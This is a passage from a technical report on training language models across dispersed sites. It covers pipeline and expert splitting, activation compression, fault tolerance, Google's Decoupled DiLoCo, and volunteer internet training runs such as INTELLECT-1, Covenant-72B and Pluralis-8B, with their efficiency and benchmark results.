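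Data-parallel replicas can train alone for hundreds of steps, but pipeline stages cannot. Larger batches do not reduce pipeline traffic either, because it depends on the number of tokens, not the number of updates. However, machines serving the same stage can divide its traffic. If ten machines serve a stage, each handles a tenth of the tokens and sends a tenth of the activations, whereas each data-parallel replica sends a full-sized update regardless of the number of replicas.

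Pipeline stages also sit idle at the start and end of each batch. The last stage waits for the first portion of text to pass through all the others, and the early stages run out of work before the batch ends. If k stages process m equal portions, each stage is busy for m out of m + k − 1 time slots. With eight stages, each is busy 53 per cent of the time if there are eight portions and 82 per cent if there are 32. Ryabinin and colleagues point out that memory limits how many portions a machine can have in progress. Some systems fill the gaps by starting the next batch before the parameters are up to date.

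Pipelines are also sensitive to latency, because data must cross the links between sites many times for each update. The table shows how latency affected the utilisation of V100 chips in tests by Ryabinin and colleagues, which used links of 500 megabits per second and sent one passage of 512 tokens at a time.

| Round-trip delay | Layers 4,096 values wide | Layers 12,288 values wide (GPT-3) | 4,096 wide, three layers per machine, 8-bit activations |
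|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 milliseconds | 29% | 79% | 87% |
| 100 milliseconds | 15% | 60% | 72% |
| 200 milliseconds | 10% | 49% | 59% |

With GPT-3-sized layers, a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, reduced utilisation by about a quarter. Faster chips would lose more utilisation, because they would finish each portion sooner and wait just as long for the next.

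Tensor parallelism would be even harder. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 megabits per second it would become practical only for layers more than 65,000 values wide, over five times the width of GPT-3.

### SWARM and the square-cube law

The table also shows that wider layers keep the chips busier. Ryabinin and colleagues attribute this to what they call the square-cube law. In their simplified model, a stage multiplies square grids of numbers, so doubling the grids' width multiplies the data to send by four and the arithmetic by eight. In a language model reading passages of fixed length, the data per token grows in proportion to the width and most of the arithmetic grows with its square, so doubling the width roughly halves the data sent per operation.

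Having to train a larger model in the same amount of time offsets part of this advantage. Model families usually grow deeper as they grow wider, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues point out in *Agora* (2026), so a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.2 times as wide. Under Chinchilla scaling it also trains on ten times as many tokens, so each boundary must carry about 22 times as much data in the same number of days. Exchanging gradients would still require more, at 50 times the bandwidth.

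When a model is split across a fixed chain of machines, one slow machine slows the whole chain, and the chain stops if any machine leaves. SWARM, a system built by Ryabinin and colleagues, therefore assigns a group of machines to each stage. Small coordinating programs send each portion of text to whichever machine in the next group has the least accumulated work, so a machine twice as fast as another receives twice as many portions. Adding a random delay of about 100 milliseconds raised the time SWARM took to process a batch through the 4,096-wide layers from 44 minutes to 48. The time for GPipe, a standard pipeline system, rose from 40 minutes to 109.

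Stages can also become unbalanced as machines come and go. Every few minutes, SWARM measures the queue of work at each stage and moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads the current parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with 32 hours of records from a changing pool of cloud machines. Without rebalancing, the pipeline achieved 83 per cent of the best possible throughput overall, but 45 per cent in the last hour. With rebalancing every five minutes, it achieved 96 per cent overall and 89 per cent in the last hour.

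The researchers also compared actual training speed with that of a pipeline on a perfect network. With ordinary layers and 8-bit activations, 400 low-end T4 chips reached 46 per cent of that speed, and 56 faster A100 chips reached 32 per cent. These figures rose to 92 and 66 per cent when each stage reused one set of parameters for 16 layers and so did more computing per transfer between stages. The researchers trained such a model for about four weeks on the T4 chips, and its loss fell much like that of a data-parallel run on 128 A100s. The model had 1 billion distinct parameters but needed as much computing as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model.

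### Squeezing the activations

Compressing activations is harder than compressing updates. When replicas compress their updates, the errors partly cancel in the average. In a pipeline, each stage computes with the distorted output of the previous one, so errors can build up through the layers. Error feedback helps little, because the correction arrives after the next stage has finished with that text. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested sending only the largest values, rounding values to fewer bits, and using a standard mathematical approximation. With compression as close to 100-fold as each method allowed, none of the models trained successfully.

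Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research developed their own method, Protocol Models, which changes the model so that its activations take less data to send. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Protocol Models restricts the layers' outputs to the same 40 of 4,096 possible directions. The running total then consists of a starting value that the receiving machine can look up from the tokens, plus a remainder that 40 numbers describe completely. The sender transmits only those 40 numbers, a 100-fold reduction. The receiver rebuilds the activations from them and sends gradients back in the same form. Neither transfer loses information, but restricting the outputs could make the model learn less well.

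Ramasinghe and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model into 32 stages on 64 low-end L4 chips. The machines were in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, connected by links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Using compression, the model trained as fast as an uncompressed version run in one region on links of at least 16 gigabits per second. The dispersed version was 13 times slower without compression.

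The evidence on quality is weaker. The only model the researchers trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter was much smaller, with 640 million parameters. Its perplexity on held-out web text was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. Pluralis used a refined version of the method in its 2026 volunteer run, but the centralised run it was compared with used the same compression, so the results don't show how compression affected quality.

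Outside researchers got worse results with the Pluralis method. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters and compared methods after equal amounts of training text. The Pluralis method substantially reduced model quality, and the reduction grew sharply with more compression. When each boundary learned its own directions, those directions differed by 53 to 72 degrees on average between boundaries, so one shared set probably fits some boundaries badly.

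With learned directions, the models scored within 1 per cent of uncompressed ones on standard tests and about 5 per cent better than with the Pluralis method. At 16-fold compression, the loss of a 150-million-parameter model rose by about 0.08. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, that increase corresponds to a compute penalty of around 1.75 for a model this small.

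Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, insert small extra layers that shrink the activations before each boundary and expand them afterwards, and train these layers with the rest of the model. With 128-fold compression, a 2-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 21.77 after 26 billion tokens, compared with 21.75 without compression.

That comparison favours the compressed model, which trained with Muon while the uncompressed one used AdamW. Belilovsky and colleagues found that switching a 512-million-parameter model from AdamW to Muon lowered its loss by the same amount as 1.6 times more compute would have. Aboudib and colleagues chose AdamW to match earlier work and because Muon spreads activations over more directions, which makes them harder to compress. A developer with one good site would have no reason to choose AdamW over Muon.

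Results for the Pluralis method may disagree partly because the baselines differed. Ramasinghe and colleagues also used AdamW, while Janson and colleagues mostly used Muon. Model size may also contribute. Avraham and colleagues used 40 directions for a model 2,048 values wide and about 51 for one 5,120 wide, so the number of directions grew much more slowly than the width. If this pattern continues, larger models could tolerate more compression, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

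With 100-fold compression, a single chain training a model like V3 would need about 73 days of transfers on the business line and 33 years on the home line. Training over home connections would therefore require many chains working in parallel.

### Several chains at once

Running several chains brings back data parallelism, because each stage then has replicas that must be kept in sync. Each replica holds only its own stage, so it exchanges less data than a replica of the whole model would. In the system Avraham and colleagues describe, the replicas of a stage average 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps, and so cover the whole stage every 400 steps.

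The replicas' parameters diverge between these exchanges, which can cause errors in the pipeline. Each machine discards its activations after sending them on and recomputes them when the gradients return. If the gradients go to a different replica, its slightly different parameters produce the wrong activations. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 lower when gradients returned to the original machine.

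Recomputing the forward pass also increases total FLOP by roughly a third, because a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Many single-site runs do the same to save memory, so dispersal is not always responsible for the extra FLOP.

Adding stages reduces each machine's memory use and synchronisation traffic but adds network crossings. In this system, every portion returns to its coordinating program between stages, so the total delay grows in proportion to the number of stages. In Pluralis's volunteer run, latency and chip type limited each machine's throughput, and bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference.

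### Splitting a model by expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters usually belong to the experts, so a developer could place different experts at different sites. Each site would need much less memory, and processing a token would involve only the few sites that hold its experts.

Placing experts at different sites is difficult because tokens are sent to new experts in nearly every layer. If a model has 60 such layers and a round trip to the experts takes 100 milliseconds, the 60 consecutive round trips add six seconds to every forward pass. A chain of eight stages needs only seven one-way crossings, which take about a third of a second. Working on many portions of data at once would hide some of the delay but not reduce the traffic, because activations would still cross the network twice per layer instead of once per stage. According to Avraham and colleagues, DeepSeek's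 engineers limited how many machines each token could visit even inside a data centre, because the links between chips were slower than usual.

Epoch AI names two projects that split a model's experts across a network, Learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025), but neither is among the largest decentralised runs it lists. Ryabinin and colleagues note that Learning@home works only with particular model designs and needs network speeds of at least 1 gigabit per second.

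### Costs and scale of the two approaches

The penalty from overtraining a smaller model is fairly predictable, and the sites can use any of the methods for infrequent synchronisation, which add their own penalty. If eight replicas carried a penalty of 1.3, for example, 10-fold overtraining would bring the total to about 2.1, assuming the two effects multiply. They may overlap somewhat, since heavy overtraining seems to hide part of the damage from drift.

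There is no fixed limit on how much memory dividing the model can save, but the efficiency loss is less certain. Part of the loss comes from machines waiting. The machines in Pluralis's volunteer run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s, so they needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity for the same work. Compression can add a separate loss by reducing the model's quality. Published estimates of this penalty range from none to a factor of about 1.75, and the higher estimate comes from a much smaller model with far less compression.

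No one has tested either approach near frontier scale. The overtraining penalties rest on a formula fitted to small models. The largest model trained over the internet by dividing it into stages is Pluralis's, which has 8.6 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly 1/16,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Covenant-72B, whose sites each held a full replica, is more than eight times as large. At 16 bytes per parameter, the Pluralis model would take up about 140 gigabytes, which two H100s could hold. It had to be divided only because the volunteers used smaller chips, so no one has yet used pipeline training over the internet for a model too large for one well-equipped site.

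## Tests with failures, slow sites and mixed hardware

Most of the experiments on intervals, replica counts and compression assumed that every replica finishes every round on time. In real runs, chips break, cables fail and some machines run slower. These problems lower goodput, most of all in runs that work in lockstep.

### Why one failure stops a lockstep run

Ordinary training needs every replica's gradients for each update, so if one chip stops, the rest of the cluster sits idle. The software must then detect the fault, replace the machine, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters and optimiser data) and repeat the steps completed since that checkpoint.

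Each stage of recovering from a failure is slow. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a faster recovery system, checkpoints are so large that developers save them infrequently. Detecting a failure takes time because a chip that has not responded may only be late. After a restart, the chips must set up their communication groups again, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs.

Slow machines are harder to spot than ones that have stopped. *MCCL* (2026) describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed. Those caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, or about a thousand training steps at four seconds each. Chips can also produce wrong numbers without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta traced six interruptions of its Llama 3 run to this fault, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

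Even when sites synchronise less often, one that breaks down halfway through a round delays the others, because both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo need every replica at each exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that DiLoCo cannot skip a failed exchange, because the exchange brings the replicas back into agreement and training may become unstable without it.

### How often large runs fail

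If parts fail independently, the average time between failures is the average life of one part divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* gives the example of network links that last five years on average. A cluster with 100,000 of them would have its first failure within half an hour.

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the usual benchmark for failure rates. *MoFa* (2025), a study of how to predict training speed, reports that the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. That is one failure for every 5.8 years of a single chip's running time. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

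The share of time lost also depends on how long each failure stalls the run:

goodput = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + stall)

With ten-minute stalls, goodput is about 95 per cent if a run fails every three hours and 75 per cent if it fails every 30 minutes. Meta and its partners report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that lockstep training on roughly 100,000 GPUs, also with ten-minute stalls, was effective only 44 per cent of the time. By the formula, that means a failure after every eight minutes of training, nearly four times as often as the Llama 3 rate predicts, unless other losses contributed.

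The remedy was to take only the replica with the broken chip offline and let the others continue. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 per cent, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The replicas still exchanged gradients as in ordinary data parallelism, so a developer with one large site can get much of this protection too.

### What late updates cost

A more radical remedy is asynchronous training, in which no replica waits for any other. Each one sends its update as soon as it finishes a round, then starts the next round from the newest shared model. An update is stale if the shared model has changed since the replica began the round.

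In *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) tested an asynchronous version of DiLoCo on a model of 20 million parameters with four replicas. Perplexity was about 44.3, compared with 41.35 for ordinary DiLoCo. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, that gap corresponds to roughly 1.5 times the compute, although this model is smaller than any used to fit the curve.

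Surprisingly, the gap was just as large when all four replicas ran at the same speed. Liu and colleagues traced it to the outer momentum. Suppose four replicas return the same change, g, and momentum is 0.9. Ordinary DiLoCo averages the four changes and moves the model by 1.9g, plus a contribution from past momentum. If the server instead applies the changes one after another, each adds to the momentum that the next one uses, and together they move the model by 12.1g. That is 6.4 times as far, but the contribution from past momentum grows only 3.4 times, so no single reduction in the learning rate can correct both.

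Updating the momentum only once every few updates received, and giving slower machines fewer steps per round, lowered perplexity to between 41.1 and 41.3, however unequal the machines were. A machine running at half speed, for example, takes 25 steps while the fastest takes 50. Giving older updates less weight or discarding the oldest barely helped. The largest model had only 150 million parameters, and with 16 replicas ordinary data parallelism reached a slightly better perplexity (40.60 against 40.98).

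Larger differences in speed are harder to handle. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) used five machines whose steps took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds. The fastest supplied 58 per cent of all updates. The two slowest supplied 12 per cent between them, and the shared model had typically changed 14 to 17 times before one of their updates arrived. The method compares each block of a late update with the current momentum and weakens the parts that point the opposite way. It lowered the final loss from 7.89 to 7.35. Giving slower machines fewer steps did not reliably help, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' result. Losses above 7 mean that this tiny model had learned very little, so the experiment is better evidence of which method copes best than of how much efficiency would be lost in training a useful model.

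### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a compromise between lockstep and fully asynchronous training. The chips are split into several independent groups, called learners, which each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own data without stopping. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared parameters and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

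As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange the model in fragments, here one of 24 at each step:

1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more learners can join.
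4. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result to everyone.

The grace window wastes no computing time because the learners keep training during the exchange, which may take up to two steps. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the limit is 20 seconds. If the first learner reports after 1 second and the transfer takes 4, 15 seconds remain, and the syncer can use part of that time to wait for the other learners.

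Each learner's weight in the merge is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its average tokens per step. For example, counting tokens in millions, a learner that has processed 24 million in 24 steps has a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. A slower one that has processed 12 million in 12 steps has a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. A third that has lost half its chips and processed 12 million in 24 smaller steps has a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6. The last two have processed the same amount of text, but the third calculated its changes from smaller, noisier batches.

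After a short interruption, a learner continues from its old parameters and receives fresh fragments. After a long one, it copies the parameters and optimiser data from a healthy learner, which keeps training. The copy is three times the size of the model. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, at 32 bits per value, copying would take about 1.8 hours on a business line of 10 gigabits per second. Google limits a recovery to 24 steps, or about 15 minutes at the pace V3 would need to finish in 100 days. Once a recovery reaches that limit, it holds up the rest of the run, so a developer with slow links would lose part of the benefit or have to synchronise less often.

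### Simulated goodput

Google tested the design by simulating failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average and that a failure takes the chip's whole group of neighbours offline until repair. After a failure, the elastic version of lockstep training pauses everywhere while the system reconfigures, then continues with fewer chips.

| Simulated chips | Lockstep | Lockstep, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners | Break-even penalty, 8 learners |
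|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% | 1.11 |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% | 1.20 |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% | 1.36 |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% | 1.52 |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% | 2.0 |

The last column divides the goodput of eight learners by that of elastic lockstep training. If the compute penalty is below this number, the eight learners finish sooner despite needing more FLOP. Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of 1.26 for eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. At that penalty, splitting the run would save time at 600,000 chips or more and take longer at 300,000 or fewer.

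Two of the assumptions matter a great deal, and they have opposite effects on the estimated losses. The assumed rate of one failure per chip per year is nearly six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. At the Llama 3 rate, it would take around 3.5 million chips for failures to be as frequent as in the 600,000-chip row. However, the lockstep figures imply stalls of only about a minute, while Meta's lasted ten minutes.

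Meta's later experience allows a rough check. If 100,000 GPUs failed every eight minutes, a learner with an eighth of them would fail about once an hour. With ten-minute stalls, its goodput would be about 86 per cent. That is almost twice what Meta got when training in lockstep, but just slightly above the 80 per cent it reached by restarting only the broken replica. At this scale, eight learners would therefore gain little over a well-run single site, and a penalty of 1.1 would cancel that gain.

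To test whether failures harm a model, Google trained real models on a few thousand chips at most and removed simulated chips from them. The failures barely changed the test scores of a 5-billion-parameter model, but that model had trained on a trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter, about ten times the usual amount. In a comparison using a 2-billion-parameter model, the eight learners trailed data parallelism on language tests after 26 billion tokens, averaging 54.4 against 55.1, but led by 64.9 to 64.5 after 1.3 trillion. The long training therefore probably made the failure test on the larger model a favourable case.

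### Unequal chips

Developers who combine several sites may have to use different chips at each. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners, four on each of two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 per cent of variation in speed.

| Rule for merging | Goodput | Language tests | Vision tests |
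|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually merged the work of one learner at a time, much as in the asynchronous training that Liu and colleagues studied. Every chip was busy, but the model was clearly worse than the one from the run that wasted 16 per cent of its time. Goodput counts the steps that chips complete, not how much the model learns from them, so high goodput alone is weak evidence that the total efficiency loss is small.

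With the grace window, training lost neither time nor noticeable quality. But this difference in speed was mild compared with the tenfold gap in Al Asif and colleagues' experiment. A learner ten times slower than the rest would miss most merges even with a grace window of a full step, the longest Google allowed.

Chips from different manufacturers are hard to use together because their usual communication software is incompatible. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes data between the two through the machines' CPUs, and a faster one that connects the chips more directly. Independent learners largely avoid the problem, because each can run on one type of chip and only finished fragments need to travel between them.

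Google also tried adding learners partway through a run, as a developer might when machines are idle at night. A run with four permanent learners grew to 16 for half of its computation. It finished in 62% of the normal time, almost exactly the theoretical minimum, with no visible loss in test scores. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% of the normal time.

### Runs between distant sites

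The simulations do not show whether the method works over real long-distance links. Google's 12-billion-parameter test ran over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with three learners in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training steps took about as long as when all eight learners shared a data centre, because each exchange fitted inside a single step. Google published speeds for this run but no measure of the finished model's quality, so its evidence on quality comes from the smaller models.

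In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported a test over a much greater distance. It trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart. The sites used different GPUs and were connected by a link of 25 gigabits per second. Exchanging the whole model once at 16 bits per parameter would take about 20 seconds over that link, compared with at least 72 milliseconds for a signal to cover the distance in fibre.

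Core Automation measured quality in bits per byte, the prediction error for each byte of text, where lower is better. The dispersed model scored about 1 per cent lower than a model given standard training with equal compute. If bits per byte follow the same curve as loss, standard training would have needed roughly 20 per cent more compute to match it. Some of the gain may come from the outer optimiser, which a developer with one site could use too, so the result doesn't show that distance helps. The test also used two replicas, which is the easiest case for quality.

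### From sixteen learners to hundreds

None of these tests used more than 16 learners. With more learners, each failure would stop a smaller share of the chips. Google's rule of thumb is that a run with M learners has about the same goodput as a lockstep run with 1/M as many chips. But at 150,000 chips, 16 learners already reach 99 per cent goodput, so dividing the run among hundreds of learners could gain at most one more percentage point.

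Adding learners can lower model quality, however. In tests of the 2-billion-parameter model without failures, going from 8 learners to 16 left the language score unchanged at about 54.5 but lowered the vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. Google suggests that larger models and more text would reduce this loss.

Merging also gets harder with more learners. Google found that the changes from different learners are almost perpendicular, so their average shrinks with the square root of the number of learners. With 16 learners the average is about a quarter as long as a single change, and with 100 it would be a tenth. Google's merging rule averages lengths and directions separately, which raised the vision score at 16 learners from 28.2 to 33.6. The rule restores the length of the average change but cannot fix its direction if that is mostly noise.

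A developer could instead combine several small sites into one learner, which would keep the number of replicas low. Those sites would then need links fast enough to exchange data at every step, and a failure at any one of them would again stop them all.

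## Public training runs over the internet

Google's tests used machines owned by one company, but several other groups have trained language models over the public internet on machines owned by many people. Their runs faced problems that simulations usually leave out, such as unreliable connections and participants who leave without warning. But each run was done only once, and hardly any had a matching run at a single site, so they are closer to case reports than to experiments.

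| Run | Machines at one time | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | What the participants exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | full updates every 100 steps, in 8-bit values |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | approved participants only | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | compressed momentum at every step |
| Covenant-72B (2026) about 24 on average, with at least 8 B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | updates every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold |
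| Pluralis-8B (2026) | about 60 from contributors, 44 from the company | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | activations for every passage, compressed 100-fold |

The FLOP figures for the first three runs are six operations per parameter per token. Pluralis measured its own.

### How the runs worked

The start-up Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, a training run on machines that 30 providers lent in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run began with four machines, grew to 14 and took 42 days. Each machine trained a full replica of the model with DiLoCo.

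Nous Research, another start-up, runs a network called Psyche. Programs on the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger, keep track of the participants, while the training data pass directly between machines. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, an early version trained a 15-billion-parameter model in 2024. A later run, Consilience 40B, used the DeMo method to compress its updates. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company described it as the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time.

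Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could take part, and at least 70 participants did. They exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage instead of connecting to one another.

The Pluralis-8B training run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Unlike the other three, it divided the model into seven stages, so no contributor held a full copy. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own machines in each of the five middle stages. Contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, did the rest of the work in the middle stages.

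### Time lost to the network

The clearest record of how distance affects utilisation comes from INTELLECT-1. Each 100-step round took about 38 minutes to compute, but the exchange that followed took much longer when the machines were farther apart.

| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
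| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Epoch AI summarises the pattern as 38 minutes of computing for every 7 minutes of synchronising. Each exchange moves about 160 gigabits per machine (2 × 10 billion parameters × 8 bits), so the effective speed was about 1.6 gigabits per second within the United States and 0.34 worldwide. Link speeds ranged from 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, and Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. They kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

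Even so, the chips did nearly as much useful work as in a company's data centre. They reached 43 per cent of their rated speed without communication and 36 per cent when training worldwide. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of dispersed training, gives 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3. The 36 per cent figure excludes pauses of 30 to 60 minutes every few days while a new machine downloaded the model.

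Covenant-72B was seven times larger and synchronised more than three times as often, yet its reported utilisation was higher, at 94.5 per cent. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues say they achieved this over connections limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

Those numbers are inconsistent if "Mb" means megabits. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one compressed update is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it would take more than two minutes and downloading the updates of 19 other participants another ten, which would lower utilisation to about 62 per cent. If the limits are in megabytes, the transfers take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported 70 seconds. The participants therefore probably had download speeds of around 4 gigabits per second, far faster than an ordinary home connection.

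Utilisation also doesn't measure how close the chips come to their rated speed while they compute. Each Covenant-72B participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, which comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over a 20-minute round. That is roughly a quarter of the rated speed of eight B200s, compared with 36 to 41 per cent for the H100s in INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues fixed the computing period at 20 minutes for everyone, so faster machines may have finished early and waited.

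Pluralis-8B lost more time. Its GPUs were busy 54 per cent of the time on average, 81 to 87 per cent in the first and last stages and 42 to 50 per cent in the middle ones. Some of this idleness was deliberate, because Avraham and colleagues put spare machines in the middle stages so that the whole chain would not stall when machines left. The last stage was the bottleneck, but they did not add machines there because more replicas would have drifted further apart, and the slower learning would have outweighed the extra speed.

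### What the test scores prove

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on the finished models and on two models trained in ordinary data centres: K2, from the open research group LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven multiple-choice tests, which cover school science, common sense and general knowledge.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
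|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, and was usually within a few points on the others. It used little more than half as much compute as Llama 2. Dispersed training is very unlikely to be more efficient than training at a single site, so the better explanation is that methods improved between 2023 and 2026. This improvement could hide a large efficiency loss from dispersal.

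One difference is the training text. Covenant-72B was trained on a newer, better-filtered collection of web pages, and finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. This final phase raised its scores on the harder tests and slightly lowered its scores on some of the easier ones. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons "are not fully controlled".

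Gains from better recipes can easily be larger than the penalties measured in DiLoCo experiments. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin, an open project that trains models in the ordinary way, has a newer mixture-of-experts recipe that was 6.7 times faster in theory than its earlier recipe, and 3.6 times faster on the chips it used. Covenant-72B is not a mixture of experts, so it did not benefit from this change. But a penalty factor of 1.5 or 2 would be hard to detect by comparing models whose recipes differ by even half as much as Marin's two recipes.

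K2 is the better baseline because it is newer and LLM360 published checkpoints from throughout its training. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* compares against K2 for these reasons, although K2 was trained on different text with a different recipe.

Small-scale experiments give a rough idea of Covenant-72B's penalty. The run sent 1.56 per cent of its values every 30 steps. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests on a 512-million-parameter model, the penalty for sending that share was about 1.5 with exchanges every 15 steps and about 4.5 with exchanges every 50. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, so Covenant-72B's may have been much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

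The scores for INTELLECT-1 are less favourable. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with Meta's LLaMA-13B, an early-2023 model trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. These scores are higher than those in the table because the models were given five worked examples first. The smaller LLaMA-7B, which took about 30 per cent less compute than INTELLECT-1, scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on MMLU but higher on HellaSwag.

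Epoch AI considers the loss of performance modest because INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used similar compute at about the same time. But that comparison sets a low bar, because the Qwen model used compute very inefficiently. A model with 1.5 billion parameters must train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to use 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with a usual optimum of about 20.

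Consilience 40B did worst. Its MMLU score of 24.2 per cent is about what guessing would give on a four-choice test, and INTELLECT-1, trained with a fifth of the compute, beat it on every test. The poor results can't be attributed to the compression. Lidin and colleagues described Consilience as an ongoing run and tested a checkpoint from its first attempt. After that attempt, Nous Research planned experiments to find a better mix of training text, a change it described as a move "from provability to performance".

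### Runs with a matching control

Pluralis's single-cluster reference model used the same text and compression as the volunteer model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of unequal machines, failed exchanges and constant turnover. The reference model's loss was slightly lower. Its run stopped after 27,000 steps, while the volunteer run lasted 60,000.

Turnover seems to have done little lasting harm. The volunteer model's loss jumped around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once, and recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests on a model of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues made some machines fail to complete the averaging. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines took part, and sped up again after the failing machines left.

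The final loss of 2.41 is a poor guide to how good a finished model would have been. Pluralis had planned for the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, and at step 60,000 it was still more than 60 per cent of its peak. Loss usually keeps dropping as the learning rate falls, so the final loss was probably well above what the method could achieve.

The other controlled comparison involves further training of an existing model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the same 36-billion-parameter model twice, once in the ordinary way and once on 24 Psyche machines in different data centres. The Psyche machines exchanged data while they computed, so they lost no time to communication, and their version scored better on a set of tests. However, the two versions used different optimisers. The starting model, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also already had most of its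 abilities, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

### The gap to frontier models

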